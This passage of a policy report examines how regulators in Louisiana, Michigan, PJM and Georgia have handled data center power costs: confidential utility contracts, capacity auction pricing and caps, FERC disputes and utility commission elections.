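The parties still examined the proposal at length. According to the transcript of the final meeting (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025), the case included 66 sets of formal information requests, written testimony from 14 witnesses and a three-day hearing in July 2025. But the commission's staff settled with Entergy on July 2, before the hearing began. Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association joined the settlement on July 11. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer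 group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists did not join, and S&P Global reports that industrial groups also objected.

An administrative law judge would normally have reviewed the evidence and written a recommendation. On August 7, Entergy, the staff and the other signatories asked the commissioners to approve the settlement without that recommendation. Hand said Entergy would have asked for the same settlement whatever the judge recommended. Susan Miller, who represented the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the parties had signed it before the hearing, so the judge could have considered it without delay.

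The commissioners met on August 20 in Plaquemine, in the south of the state. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) list 18 speakers besides Entergy and the staff. Two, from economic development groups, supported the plants. The other 16 opposed the deal or asked for more time and stronger protections. Commissioner Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, pointed out that the critics did not live in the poor parishes that needed the jobs. Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, from New Orleans, said that people she knew there had to work and couldn't come to "a random meeting on a Wednesday in Plaquemine."

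Several speakers asked the commission to wait until October, when it had originally planned to decide. The commission voted that day, approving the settlement 4–1. Davante Lewis, who voted no, praised the staff's work but objected to approving three plants for one customer without competitive bids. He said his job was to trust but verify, and that "there's a lot of things that I just cannot verify at this moment."

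### Illustration: a 15-year contract for a 30-year plant

Suppose a gas plant costs $1 billion and the utility writes it off evenly over 30 years. When a 15-year contract ends, $500 million is still unpaid. If the data center renews its contract, it keeps paying. If it leaves and nobody else needs the plant, the $500 million becomes a stranded cost, which the remaining customers pay unless the commission makes the utility's shareholders absorb it.

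The data center would have paid more than half of the total bill by then, because a utility also earns a return on the part of the plant that customers haven't yet paid off. If that return is 8%, the plant costs $113 million in its first year and $36 million in its last. The data center would pay about $1.4 billion over its 15 years, and whoever used the plant afterward would pay about $820 million. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the Louisiana staff, likewise said that Entergy's plants will be cheaper in their second 15 years.

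Hand said that if Meta left, the plants would be a gift to other customers, who would get "half paid for generators" just as the region's older ones wore out. By 2041, he said, about 17,000 MW of the region's gas plants would be approaching 30 to 40 years old, and another 10,000 MW would be over 55. Windy Beck, of the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, thought the unpaid half showed that customers lacked protection. When Lewis asked what would happen if gas became too expensive to run the plants economically, Sisung acknowledged that customers might have to pay the remaining cost, though he thought it unlikely. Who is right depends on gas prices and the demand for power in the 2040s.

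A different problem arises if Meta leaves before the 15 years are up. According to the staff, Meta's minimum bill covers the full cost of the plants, including overruns, for as long as it stays, but the fee for leaving early covers only their originally projected cost. If the $1 billion plant in the illustration cost $1.2 billion, the fee would not cover the extra $200 million. Sisung said Entergy had tried and failed to get Meta to cover this. Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the staff, reassured Lewis that customers would lose only if there was both an overrun and an early exit, which she hoped were remote possibilities. In November 2026, the radio journalist Drew Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the plants was over its original budget, so customers would now lose if Meta left early.

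Some costs fall on other customers even if Meta stays. Logan Burke, of the Alliance, told the commissioners that everyone would pay for half a billion dollars of new transmission and share the cost of operating and maintaining the plants. Hand expected the net effect on a monthly bill to be about a dollar, up or down. At the NARUC roundtable five months later, Louisiana was said to make large customers finance all their new generation and associated infrastructure, which overstates Meta's obligations under the settlement.

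### Michigan decides in 45 days

Saline Township had already voted against the data center and then settled with the developers who sued. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced the project on October 30, 2025. On November 3, DTE asked the commission to approve two contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. One was for the site's electricity and the other for 1,383 MW of battery storage, equal to the data center's load.

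Michigan's other large utility, Consumers Energy, had proposed general terms for all its data centers. DTE preferred to negotiate its first contract individually while "aiming to avoid public vetting of the deal", as Gander Newsroom put it. The draft contract would run 19 years. After that long, the plant in the illustration would still have $367 million unpaid.

DTE asked for *ex parte* approval, meaning the commission would decide without a contested case, a trial-like procedure open to intervenors. Michigan law lets the commission skip a contested case if its approval won't increase rates or the cost of serving customers. But residents and some lawmakers wanted one largely to find out whether the data center would raise bills or leave stranded costs, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The commission therefore had to decide the main disputed question in DTE's favor before it could skip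 the contested case.

The public could still comment. *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025) reported that more than 800 people attended an online hearing and that the commission received over 5,000 written comments. The Michigan commission said in its notice inviting people to speak that, like Wisconsin's commission, it had no say over siting, construction or water use. On December 18, the three commissioners approved the contracts unanimously. Their chair, Dan Scripps, said the commission had reviewed all the redacted material and made sure that no costs would pass to other customers, Planet Detroit reported. Attorney General Dana Nessel called DTE's filing a "secret application" in a statement carried by The Saline Post's *AG Nessel "Extremely Disappointed" by MPSC on DTE/Data Center Decision*.

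The commission did attach conditions, which DTE accepted in January. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the data center that it can't recover from Green Chile, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). In a power emergency, DTE must also cut off the data center before other customers. On paper, the first condition is stronger than anything in Louisiana, because it covers every reason the customer might fail to pay. It also puts the loss on DTE, which can judge the risk.

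Nessel and others asked the commission to rehear or reopen the case. It refused on March 27, 2026, finding that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring such a challenge, according to T&D World's *Michigan Public Service Commission Approves Six Energy Storage Projects Totaling 1,332 MW*. The Michigan Department of Attorney General complained in *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026) that the commissioners gave no explanation at their meeting. The commission gave its reasons in a written order.

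On the same day, and again without a contested case, the commission approved the first 332 MW of batteries. Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2026) puts their average cost at $14.40 per kilowatt per month, or about $57 million a year in total. Green Chile is to pay all of it. According to the order, the commission has not yet approved any method for allocating or recovering these costs and will review them in a later rate case. Scripps's assurance therefore depends partly on decisions the commission has yet to make.

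The commission has since approved individual contracts, the approach DTE prefers, for another customer. On October 1, 2026, it accepted DTE's terms for a 1-gigawatt Google data center in Van Buren Township, according to Allnutt's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026). Nessel asked for a rehearing of that decision too, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (2026).

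### The terms that are public

| | Entergy and Meta | DTE and Green Chile (Oracle) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 15 years | 19 years in the draft supply contract; 15 years of payments for the batteries |
| New plants or batteries | Minimum bill covers the gas plants while the contract lasts | Customer pays the full cost of the batteries and receives their market revenue |
| Customer leaves or can't pay | Exit fee based on projected costs, with a guarantee from Meta | DTE absorbs what it can't recover |
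| What the commission approved | The plants and the settlement, but expressly not the contracts | The contracts, but not how DTE will recover its costs |
| Who could check the confidential terms | The commission, its staff, and intervenors who signed a confidentiality agreement | The commission; without a contested case, no intervenor could demand them |

### Arguments for confidentiality and speed

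Sisung told the Louisiana commissioners that disclosing the market-sensitive information in the contracts would put the customer at a competitive disadvantage. Shelton added that data center developers compete and that confidentiality is common in such deals. For example, a rival could learn from a detailed contract how fast Meta planned to expand and what it was willing to pay.

States competed partly on speed. Louisiana was "not on their radar" when Entergy first approached Meta, Hand said, and a state that can offer power first has a better chance of attracting the investment. Campbell, who had spent 50 years in politics trying to bring jobs to north Louisiana, considered losing the project a greater risk than some mistakes in the contract. The staff's consultants had spent ten months on the case and saw no benefit in waiting another month.

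Supporters also argued that private negotiation had produced good safeguards. Hand said the judge's recommendation might have lacked some of the settlement's protections. Even Lewis thought the staff had improved the deal from the original application. The settlement was public except for one attachment, and any intervenor who signed a nondisclosure agreement could read the confidential contracts. Sisung said "there was no backroom deal".

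The critics replied that many of the safeguards were in the contracts, not the settlement. Burke said the settlement left customers at the mercy of "a non-public contract between two corporations", and it did not approve even the minimum bill. Shelton saw an advantage in withholding approval, because the commission would "keep its powder dry" and could hold Entergy responsible if the company later weakened the contracts. Entergy had to notify the commission of changes, but maintained that the commission had no authority over the agreements. Miller, however, feared that if a court agreed with Entergy after the plants were approved, it would be too late to fix the contracts.

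Miller's best example was Meta's guarantee. Laidley is a company formed in 2024 to hold this project, and she said it has no money of its own. If Laidley stops paying, other customers depend on the guarantee. The staff had asked for a legal opinion on whether the guarantee was enforceable, and Hand told the commissioners that a New York law firm had provided one. But nobody had put the opinion in the record, so the other parties couldn't read it or ask about it.

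A competitor could probably learn little from that opinion, or from exit fees, contract lengths and credit standards. Wisconsin's commission published those terms for every very large customer of We Energies, and Microsoft praised the result. The argument that disclosure would help competitors is more convincing for prices and construction schedules. Critics of the Louisiana deal could at least test the confidential terms, though they couldn't tell ratepayers exactly what they had found, while ratepayers in Michigan had to rely on the commission's own assessment.

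In Wisconsin, consumer advocates and utility lawyers argued publicly about Oracle's debt and whether a BBB rating was good enough. But Michigan's commission approved contracts with an Oracle subsidiary without a contested case in which anyone could have raised the same questions and demanded an answer.

### What the public learned anyway

Even without the contracts, speakers in Plaquemine could ask whether the AI business would last. "We don't know what AI is going to be like in 15 years," said Lauren Nagel, who keeps her thermostat at 80 degrees to afford her electric bill. Alicia Cerquone, from Baton Rouge, called the AI market a bubble and compared it to the state's earlier bet on petrochemicals. As in Wisconsin, a utility commission could take this worry into account.

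Hand answered that Meta was unlikely to invest more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and then leave after 15 years. He also said that Meta, with a market value approaching $2 trillion, was a better guarantor than any bank. Victoria Riggs, from New Orleans, said Meta could easily afford to leave because the $10 billion was less than 1% of its value. Both have a point, since Meta's size makes it more likely to be able to pay an exit fee but also reduces the chance that a fee would deter it from leaving.

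The case also showed how uncertain the site's size was. Lewis said he had heard figures from 2.2 gigawatts to a future 5 gigawatts, the higher figure from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hand replied that Entergy was planning for 2.2, plus some additional load. Less than eight months later, the commission was considering seven more gas plants for the same campus. In Michigan, the load was public to the nearest megawatt, and ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan regulators approve DTE contract for massive Saline Township data center* (2025) reports 2.2 million square feet of buildings on 575 acres, with another 476 acres nearby. Bridge Michigan reports that the buildings will house servers for training AI models.

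Rosenberg asked the Louisiana commissioners what data Meta would collect at the site and who would oversee it, and mentioned "nefarious usages of surveillance and AI". Lewis promised to bring Entergy or Meta back to answer Rosenberg's questions about water and jobs. The commission voted without recalling either company, and nobody addressed the question about surveillance.

### The Lightning Initiative

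Louisiana has since made fast approval a regular option. In December 2025, Governor Jeff Landry signed an executive order that allowed quicker decisions on large projects such as data centers, according to Louisiana Radio Network (2026). On April 15, 2026, the commission voted 4–1 to use its version of this process, the Lightning Initiative, for Entergy's seven additional plants and to decide on them in December.

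According to Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1* (2026), the new plants would have a combined capacity of 5,200 MW, more than twice that of the first three, and the process again leaves out the judge's recommendation. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan thought the schedule gave the commission "enough time to make good policy". In the first Meta case, Entergy had to justify skipping the recommendation after a full hearing, but under the Lightning Initiative the commissioners agreed eight months before the vote to skip it.

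Gallinaro (2026), in *Entergy proposal to build additional gas plants in Richland Parish*, reported in August that three groups had joined to challenge the plan. That month, Drew Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*, revealed that Larry Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting projects for Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. A party to a case may properly propose wording to a regulator, but other parties can respond only if they know about it.

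Opponents are asking a judge to stop the commission's December 16, 2026 vote on the seven plants. They argue that the commission adopted the fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

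## The PJM capacity auction

The Louisiana and Michigan commissions each knew which customer they were dealing with. Data centers also affect the bills of people who live far from any of them, through PJM's capacity auction. In July 2026, PJM agreed to pay $16.4 billion for power plants and other resources to be available for one year. Its market monitor attributed 38% of that sum to data centers. Households will pay much of the bill but don't take part in the auction.

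### How PJM sets the price

A plant receives the payment for being available on top of what it earns from selling electricity. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities, explains that energy sales alone may not cover the cost of all the plants the grid needs. PJM introduced the auction in 2007 and normally buys capacity three years ahead so that developers have time to build. The compressed schedule for the July 2026 auction left only about 23 months.

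PJM first forecasts the highest demand of the delivery year, which runs from June to May. A statistical model accounts for weather, economic growth and trends in appliances. Most data centers enter the forecast separately, as "large load adjustments" that utilities submit for their own territories. Engineers then simulate thousands of combinations of weather and plant failures to find how much spare capacity would limit shortages to one day in ten years. For 2028/2029, that was 20% of peak demand. PJM also discounts each plant's capacity for the risk that the plant won't be available when it is most needed. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists a requirement of 156,013 MW, measured in these discounted megawatts.

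PJM also decides what this capacity is worth to customers by drawing a demand curve on their behalf. If supply is 99% of the requirement or less, PJM pays the maximum price, which depends on the estimated cost of building a new plant. The price falls to half the maximum at 101.5% of the requirement and to zero at 106%. The difference between 99% and 101.5% is only about 3,900 MW, so adding roughly four AI campuses of 1,000 MW each could double the price if supply stayed the same.

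Plant owners submit offers, and PJM accepts them, starting with the cheapest, until supply meets the curve. Every accepted seller receives the same price. If a few owners have too much market power, PJM limits the price of offers from existing plants, as it did across the region in July. In the last three auctions, a temporary cap also kept the price below the curve's maximum. The July cap was $325 per megawatt for each day of the year (MW-day).

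### The July 2026 result

The price reached the cap everywhere in PJM, which gives the headline total:

138,318 MW × $325 per MW-day × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

Customers will not pay exactly this amount, because many utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. For example, a utility might need 10,000 MW for its customers and own 9,000 MW. It would pay $1.19 billion in the auction and receive $1.07 billion for its own plants, so its net cost would be $119 million, the price of the 1,000 MW it doesn't own. Its customers would still pay for its plants through ordinary rates, but a higher auction price wouldn't raise that part of the bill.

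Even at the capped price, PJM could not buy enough capacity. It was 6,831 MW short of its requirement after counting the 10,864 MW that some utilities arranged outside the auction. The reserve will be 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM (2026) said that the shortfall does not necessarily mean the system will fail to meet demand, but that it would have to operate with slimmer reserves and more risk.

New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW, about half of what a 1,000 MW campus would draw. Total offers rose by 3,447 MW, mainly because PJM gave existing plants more credit for reliability and owners kept less capacity out of the auction. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the system fails to bring in new capacity and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

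PJM also simulated the auction without the cap. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region, and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion, for only 77 MW of additional capacity. With these offers, the cap saved customers a lot of money and barely reduced reliability. PJM cautions that it doesn't know how sellers would have bid without a cap, and that a low cap can reduce investment.

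Because the price is already at the cap, adding another data center to the forecast increases the shortfall instead of the price.

### From the wholesale charge to a household bill

PJM charges each retail supplier the auction price multiplied by the capacity its customers need. Suppose a supplier has to buy three kilowatts for one household. That capacity cost $32 a year at the 2024/2025 price of $28.92, and costs $356 a year, or about $30 a month, at $325. The household pays this through its general charge for electricity supply, beginning two years after the auction.

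How much of the capacity charge reaches households depends on the state. Lahvis and colleagues describe New Jersey's ratepayers as "directly and fully exposed", because the state separated its utilities from power generation and relies on PJM's markets. Average bills there rose by about 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. According to Utility Dive, Maryland's ratepayer advocate estimated that the July 2024 auction could raise bills by 2% to 24%, depending on location. The charge affects bills less where utilities own most of the plants they need. A state commission can then decide how much of the charge falls on data centers, as Wisconsin's did with the cost of new plants.

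Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale power costs for the year had risen 46% to $56.7 billion by late August, according to the monitor.

### The auction without data centers

To estimate the effect of data centers on an auction, the monitoring firm, Monitoring Analytics, reruns it with the sellers' actual offers but without data centers' existing and forecast demand. It attributes the difference in total revenue to data centers. It has used the same approach for many other factors. For example, *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) tested how a proposed price cap and floor would have changed the July 2024 auction.

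A small change in demand can have a large effect on total cost because all sellers receive the same price. Suppose a region without data centers needs 100,000 MW at $200 per MW-day, for a total of $7.3 billion a year. If data centers add 5,000 MW and raise the price to $300, the total rises to $11.5 billion. The monitor's method would attribute the extra $4.2 billion to data centers. They would pay about $0.55 billion of it, and other customers would pay the remaining $3.65 billion for the same capacity as before. The monitor's figure is therefore larger than the cost that data centers shift to other customers.

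| Auction | Delivery year | Price per MW-day in most of PJM | Total | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| July 2025 | 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| December 2025 | 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

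Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, told Utility Dive that $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the four auctions, or 46%, was attributable to data centers. Their share has fallen, but that doesn't mean they matter less, because the cap limits the actual total while the simulated total without data centers can keep rising as supply tightens.

In the December 2025 auction, most of the attributed cost came from data centers not yet built, as it did in the first auction in the table. RTO Insider quotes the monitor's finding that forecast data center demand alone increased revenue by 115%.

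### Objections to the monitor's figures

PJM has disputed the monitor's account since the first of these auctions, publishing a rebuttal in October 2024, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM accepts that data centers raised demand but puts more weight on the difficulty of adding supply. It blamed the December 2025 shortfall on both the "unprecedented surge in data center load" and "global supply chain friction". The monitor had already rejected this kind of argument in a June 2025 report quoted by the association, calling it "misleading" to describe the results as simply a reflection of supply and demand, because ordinary growth had not caused the shortage.

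The two accounts are compatible, because a shortage can have several causes and removing any one of them may bring the price down. In 2024, Talen Energy had contracts pending that would pay it to keep two power plants open for reliability, but PJM did not count such plants in its auction. An association of state regulators estimated that leaving them out of the next auction would cost $14.5 billion, Utility Dive reported. That is more than the monitor has attributed to data centers in any single auction. Estimates like these can't be added together, and they don't show how much each cause contributed to the high price.

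The monitor's simulation also keeps the sellers' offers fixed. If nobody had expected data centers, more owners might have closed old plants because of low prices, and capacity would then have cost more than in the simulation.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure and power, makes a different criticism. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both they and the monitor could be right, since a flawed capacity requirement and a surge in demand can both raise the same price.

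These objections don't show that data centers had little effect. Lahvis and colleagues discuss slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertain market rules at length, but still call data centers the main cause of the current risk to supply. The evidence is weaker for a precise figure such as 38%, and weaker still for treating all $29.4 billion as a subsidy to AI companies.

### A forecast of how much AI companies will build

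Since so much of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet, PJM has to judge in its load forecast how much the AI industry will grow. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential ratepayers, told PJM that its utilities' forecasts of data center growth were far too high. The utilities projected 32 gigawatts of new data centers in PJM by 2028, about as much as estimates for the entire country. At the office's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, companies would have to invest about $960 billion in PJM's territory.

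PJM has misjudged demand before. In 2010, it warned that New Jersey could face blackouts within two or three years. Lahvis and colleagues call the warning a false alarm, because the forecasts had not fully accounted for the recession.

PJM has since tightened its rules. A new large load now counts as "firm" only if it is at least 50 MW and is backed by both a financial commitment from the developer and an obligation such as a service agreement or construction commitment. State regulators can review the utilities' submissions, and PJM has hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to prepare an independent forecast.

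Early results support the skeptics. Utilities lowered their large-load forecasts so much that the gap PJM needs to fill for 2028/2029 could shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If the gap shrinks that far, more than nine-tenths of the July shortfall existed only in the forecast. PJM can adjust for this in smaller auctions before the delivery year, but it has already bought 138,318 MW at the capped price.

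Local opposition can affect the forecast too. In a letter to PJM's board, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel cited "the adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers" and the stricter vetting as reasons the next forecast could look quite different. A council that refuses a rezoning may therefore help lower bills hundreds of miles away, as long as the developer doesn't build elsewhere in PJM.

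### Who has a voice

PJM's members vote in five sectors: generation owners, transmission owners, other suppliers, electric distributors and end-use customers. Each sector has one vote, however many members it has, and that vote is split in proportion to its members' votes for and against. A proposal needs two-thirds of the total, or about 3.34 out of 5. Two sectors can block a proposal if all their voting members oppose it, because the other three sectors can contribute at most 3.

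In *Can Capacity Markets Be Designed by Democracy?* (2018), Kyungjin Yoo and Seth Blumsack modeled how PJM members vote and found that opposing coalitions of buyers and sellers can produce deadlock over capacity rules. Members also deadlocked over data centers in November 2025, when they voted on a dozen proposals for large loads and none received two-thirds of the vote.

When PJM's members deadlock, the board they elect decides. The board must consult them about changes to the capacity market, but it can send its own proposal to FERC without their approval. State governments have no vote, although their regulators advise PJM through a joint organization. State consumer advocates, who are the closest thing households have to a representative, vote in the end-use sector alongside industrial companies with quite different interests.

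Advocates and other outsiders have more influence at FERC, where they can file complaints that PJM has to answer. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) supported a complaint in which the monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM can require large loads to wait until the grid can serve them reliably. The office argued that existing consumers were paying unreasonable prices "for less reliable service quality". According to Particle.news, the Data Center Coalition (an industry group) and an association of power producers asked FERC to dismiss the complaint.

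The case of the two Talen plants shows that a complaint can work. After several groups challenged PJM's treatment of such plants in 2024, with support from the monitor and state regulators, PJM asked to postpone its next auction to consider changes. In the July 2026 auction, it entered certain plants of this kind at a price of zero and credited the revenue to customers. The groups' arguments changed the outcome, possibly by billions of dollars, but making them required lawyers, expert estimates and knowledge of a rule that few ratepayers have heard of.

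### How the price became political

The price rose ninefold in the July 2024 auction. In November, six consumer offices, writing as the Joint Consumer Advocates (2024), complained to FERC that prices had reached record levels even though the region had adequate supply. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, then filed another complaint. In early 2025 he and PJM agreed on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, which protects plant owners if prices collapse. FERC approved the deal for two auctions. Utility Dive reported that the monitor estimates the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in those auctions.

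Other governors joined in, and Shapiro threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint statement of principles. They wanted PJM to extend the cap and to buy new capacity that the data centers needing it would pay for. PJM extended the cap for two more auctions. The White House also obtained the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay for their own power.

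These politicians got a lower price in a few months, which the members' votes had not achieved. Voters can hold a governor responsible for their electric bills, and a governor, unlike a consumer advocate, can threaten to leave PJM. However, the bargaining was about price and supply, and the cap does not settle how many data centers the region should have.

### New Jersey's investigation

New Jersey's legislature ordered its utility commission in August 2025 to investigate whether the auction provides a reliable supply at the lowest possible cost. Lahvis and colleagues answered a year later that the auction had generally done so in the past, but can't under present conditions. A one-year price is too short a commitment to persuade investors to build a plant, especially when the forecast and the rules may change. In May 2026, PJM had reached a similar conclusion about its own market.

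Longer contracts would help investors but expose ratepayers to stranded costs, the risk Louisiana took with Meta's gas plants. Lahvis and colleagues therefore recommend that data centers bear the costs and risks. PJM is also considering different levels of reliability for different customers, with some agreeing to lose power first.

New Jersey's commission opposed the auction's design from the beginning, in 2006, because it thought prices would be too volatile to finance new plants. In 2011, the state ordered its utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity. Existing generators and two utilities sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the program in 2014 because it effectively set a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. The US Supreme Court ruled against a similar Maryland program in 2016. States still control retail rates and the siting of plants, and they can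 support new plants if they don't tie the payments to the auction, but New Jersey's legislature cannot lower the auction price it investigated.

### The backstop and "connect and manage"

PJM's board proposed two emergency measures in July 2026. The first is a "reliability backstop", a one-time purchase of capacity under contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would charge the cost to retail suppliers, mainly in areas where large loads are growing. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's warning that the plan depends on states to protect their retail customers from cost shifts. Without such protection, a supplier charged because of data centers could spread the cost over all its customers.

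In comments to PJM, the Joint Consumer Advocates objected that the first version was not targeted well enough, because suppliers without any data centers could have to pay. They wanted PJM to take new data centers out of the main auction and buy capacity for them separately. Maryland's advocate warned that the backstop could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

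FERC shared some of the concern about who would pay. On September 29, it accepted much of the plan but suspended it for five months, and PJM had to cancel a bidding period due to open the next day. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). A month later, PJM filed new terms (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*). Under these, it would divide the cost according to the growth of large loads between summer 2026 and 2028/2029. Bidding would start on March 1, 2027, with an average price of up to $555 per MW-day, about what the July auction would have produced without a cap.

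The second measure, "connect and manage", would let data centers connect before the region had enough power plants if PJM could curtail their power when supply ran short. FERC mostly rejected this plan in October. Howland reported that it intruded on state authority and appeared to discriminate against some customers. Michigan's commission had already imposed a similar condition on DTE's contract with Oracle's subsidiary, so states may be able to require curtailment terms that PJM cannot.

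### FERC's other cases on large loads

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write rules for co-location, in which a data center connects next to a power plant, and in April 2026 it told PJM to redo part of them, according to Energy Central. In June, it issued orders to PJM and five other grid operators on connecting large loads more generally. Advocates from five states complained that the June order for PJM failed to settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Wisconsin's commission had struggled to assign the same kind of cost.

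The federal government has moved closer to the advocates' position on who should pay. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. Howland reports that some of the other grid operators, in their November responses to FERC, focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and more transparent costs. FERC has not yet decided whether the responses are good enough.

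FERC also wants to change how PJM makes decisions. In July, its chair threatened to impose reforms if PJM did not adopt its own by September. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reports broad support for a more independent board and more influence for the states, possibly with members' votes made advisory. Some also wanted PJM's mission to include the public interest. In November, the campaign group Consumers for a Better Grid was still urging FERC to keep its promises. The reforms would mostly shift power from companies to the board and state officials. Households would gain influence only indirectly, through the officials they elect.

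### The dispute over the December auction

PJM scheduled its next auction, which covers 2029/2030, for December 9, 2026. On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it could take data centers out of the forecast. The monitor also wanted a delay, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026).

The board refused. Its chair, Paula Conboy, replied that PJM had set the date two years earlier and that a late change would disrupt the market. She added that the price cap still protected customers, and that removing data centers from the forecast could leave the region with too little capacity. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports that advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to intervene. They want a separate auction for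 data centers and warn that FERC may be unable to order refunds or a rerun once PJM has held the main auction.

PJM's lawyers called this a "sweeping change" that FERC could not settle in less than two weeks, and said that PJM deals with uncertain forecasts all the time. The timing objection is reasonable, although Maryland's advocate had raised the problem with the forecast more than a year earlier. The advocates also note that the delivery year is two and a half years away. PJM has held auctions closer to the year they covered, including the one in July.

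The utility Exelon has asked FERC for a more permanent change, a "prompt" auction that PJM would hold shortly before the delivery year (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). PJM would know by then which data centers exist, but developers would have less time to respond to a high price by building new plants.

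## Georgia voters replace their utility regulators

Georgia lies outside PJM, and its households have more direct influence over what they pay for electricity because voters elect the state's utility commissioners. In November 2025, Democrats took two of the five seats on the Georgia Public Service Commission from Republicans. They won a third in November 2026 and will have a majority from January 2027, their first in 30 years, according to Jones's *Democrats flip control of Georgia utility commission for first time in decades* (2026). The old commission had already approved nearly 10,000 MW of new capacity, mostly for data centers.

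### The 2025 and 2026 elections

The commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility and a subsidiary of Southern Company. Commissioners serve staggered six-year terms. Each must live in a particular district, but the whole state votes on every seat, according to Axios' *2025 elections* (2025). Residents of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, sued over this system because they thought it diluted Black votes. The lawsuit held up all commission elections from 2020 until 2025.

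During that gap, the all-Republican commission approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to Swartz (2026) in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. The Washington Examiner's *Georgia Democrats turn data center backlash into fight for utility commission control* attributes the increases partly to two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle and partly to growing demand from data centers.

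The Democratic candidates in 2025, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, campaigned on these increases and on data centers. During the primary, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Hubbard promised to fight for "all those who deserve a lower power bill". The Republican incumbents emphasized a reliable grid and had taken steps to protect households. A January 2025 rule let Georgia Power require minimum payments and longer contracts from very large customers, and in July the commission froze base rates through 2028. When the rule passed, Tim Echols, one of the incumbents, said that data centers "will need to bear the cost of their electricity acquisition" (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2025). Both parties therefore agreed in principle that data centers should pay their own way, but the Democrats argued that voters couldn't trust the incumbents to make them do so.

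| Election | Seat | Democrat | Republican | Votes in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | District 2 | Alicia Johnson, 62.7% | Tim Echols, 37.3% | 1.56 million |
| November 2025 | District 3, for one year | Peter Hubbard, 62.9% | Fitz Johnson, 37.1% | 1.56 million |
| November 2026 | District 3 | Peter Hubbard, 56.4% | Fitz Johnson, 43.6% | 4.15 million |
| November 2026 | District 5 | Shelia Edwards, 55.3% | Josh Tolbert, 44.7% | 4.16 million |

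The 2025 vote shares are calculated from the counts in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025), which also lists 1,581,077 ballots cast. That was 21.9% of the 7,205,006 registered voters listed in Athens Politics Nerd's *2025 General Election Results*. The Secretary of State certified the 2026 results in November (Tagami, 2026, *It's official*).

### Was it about electric bills?

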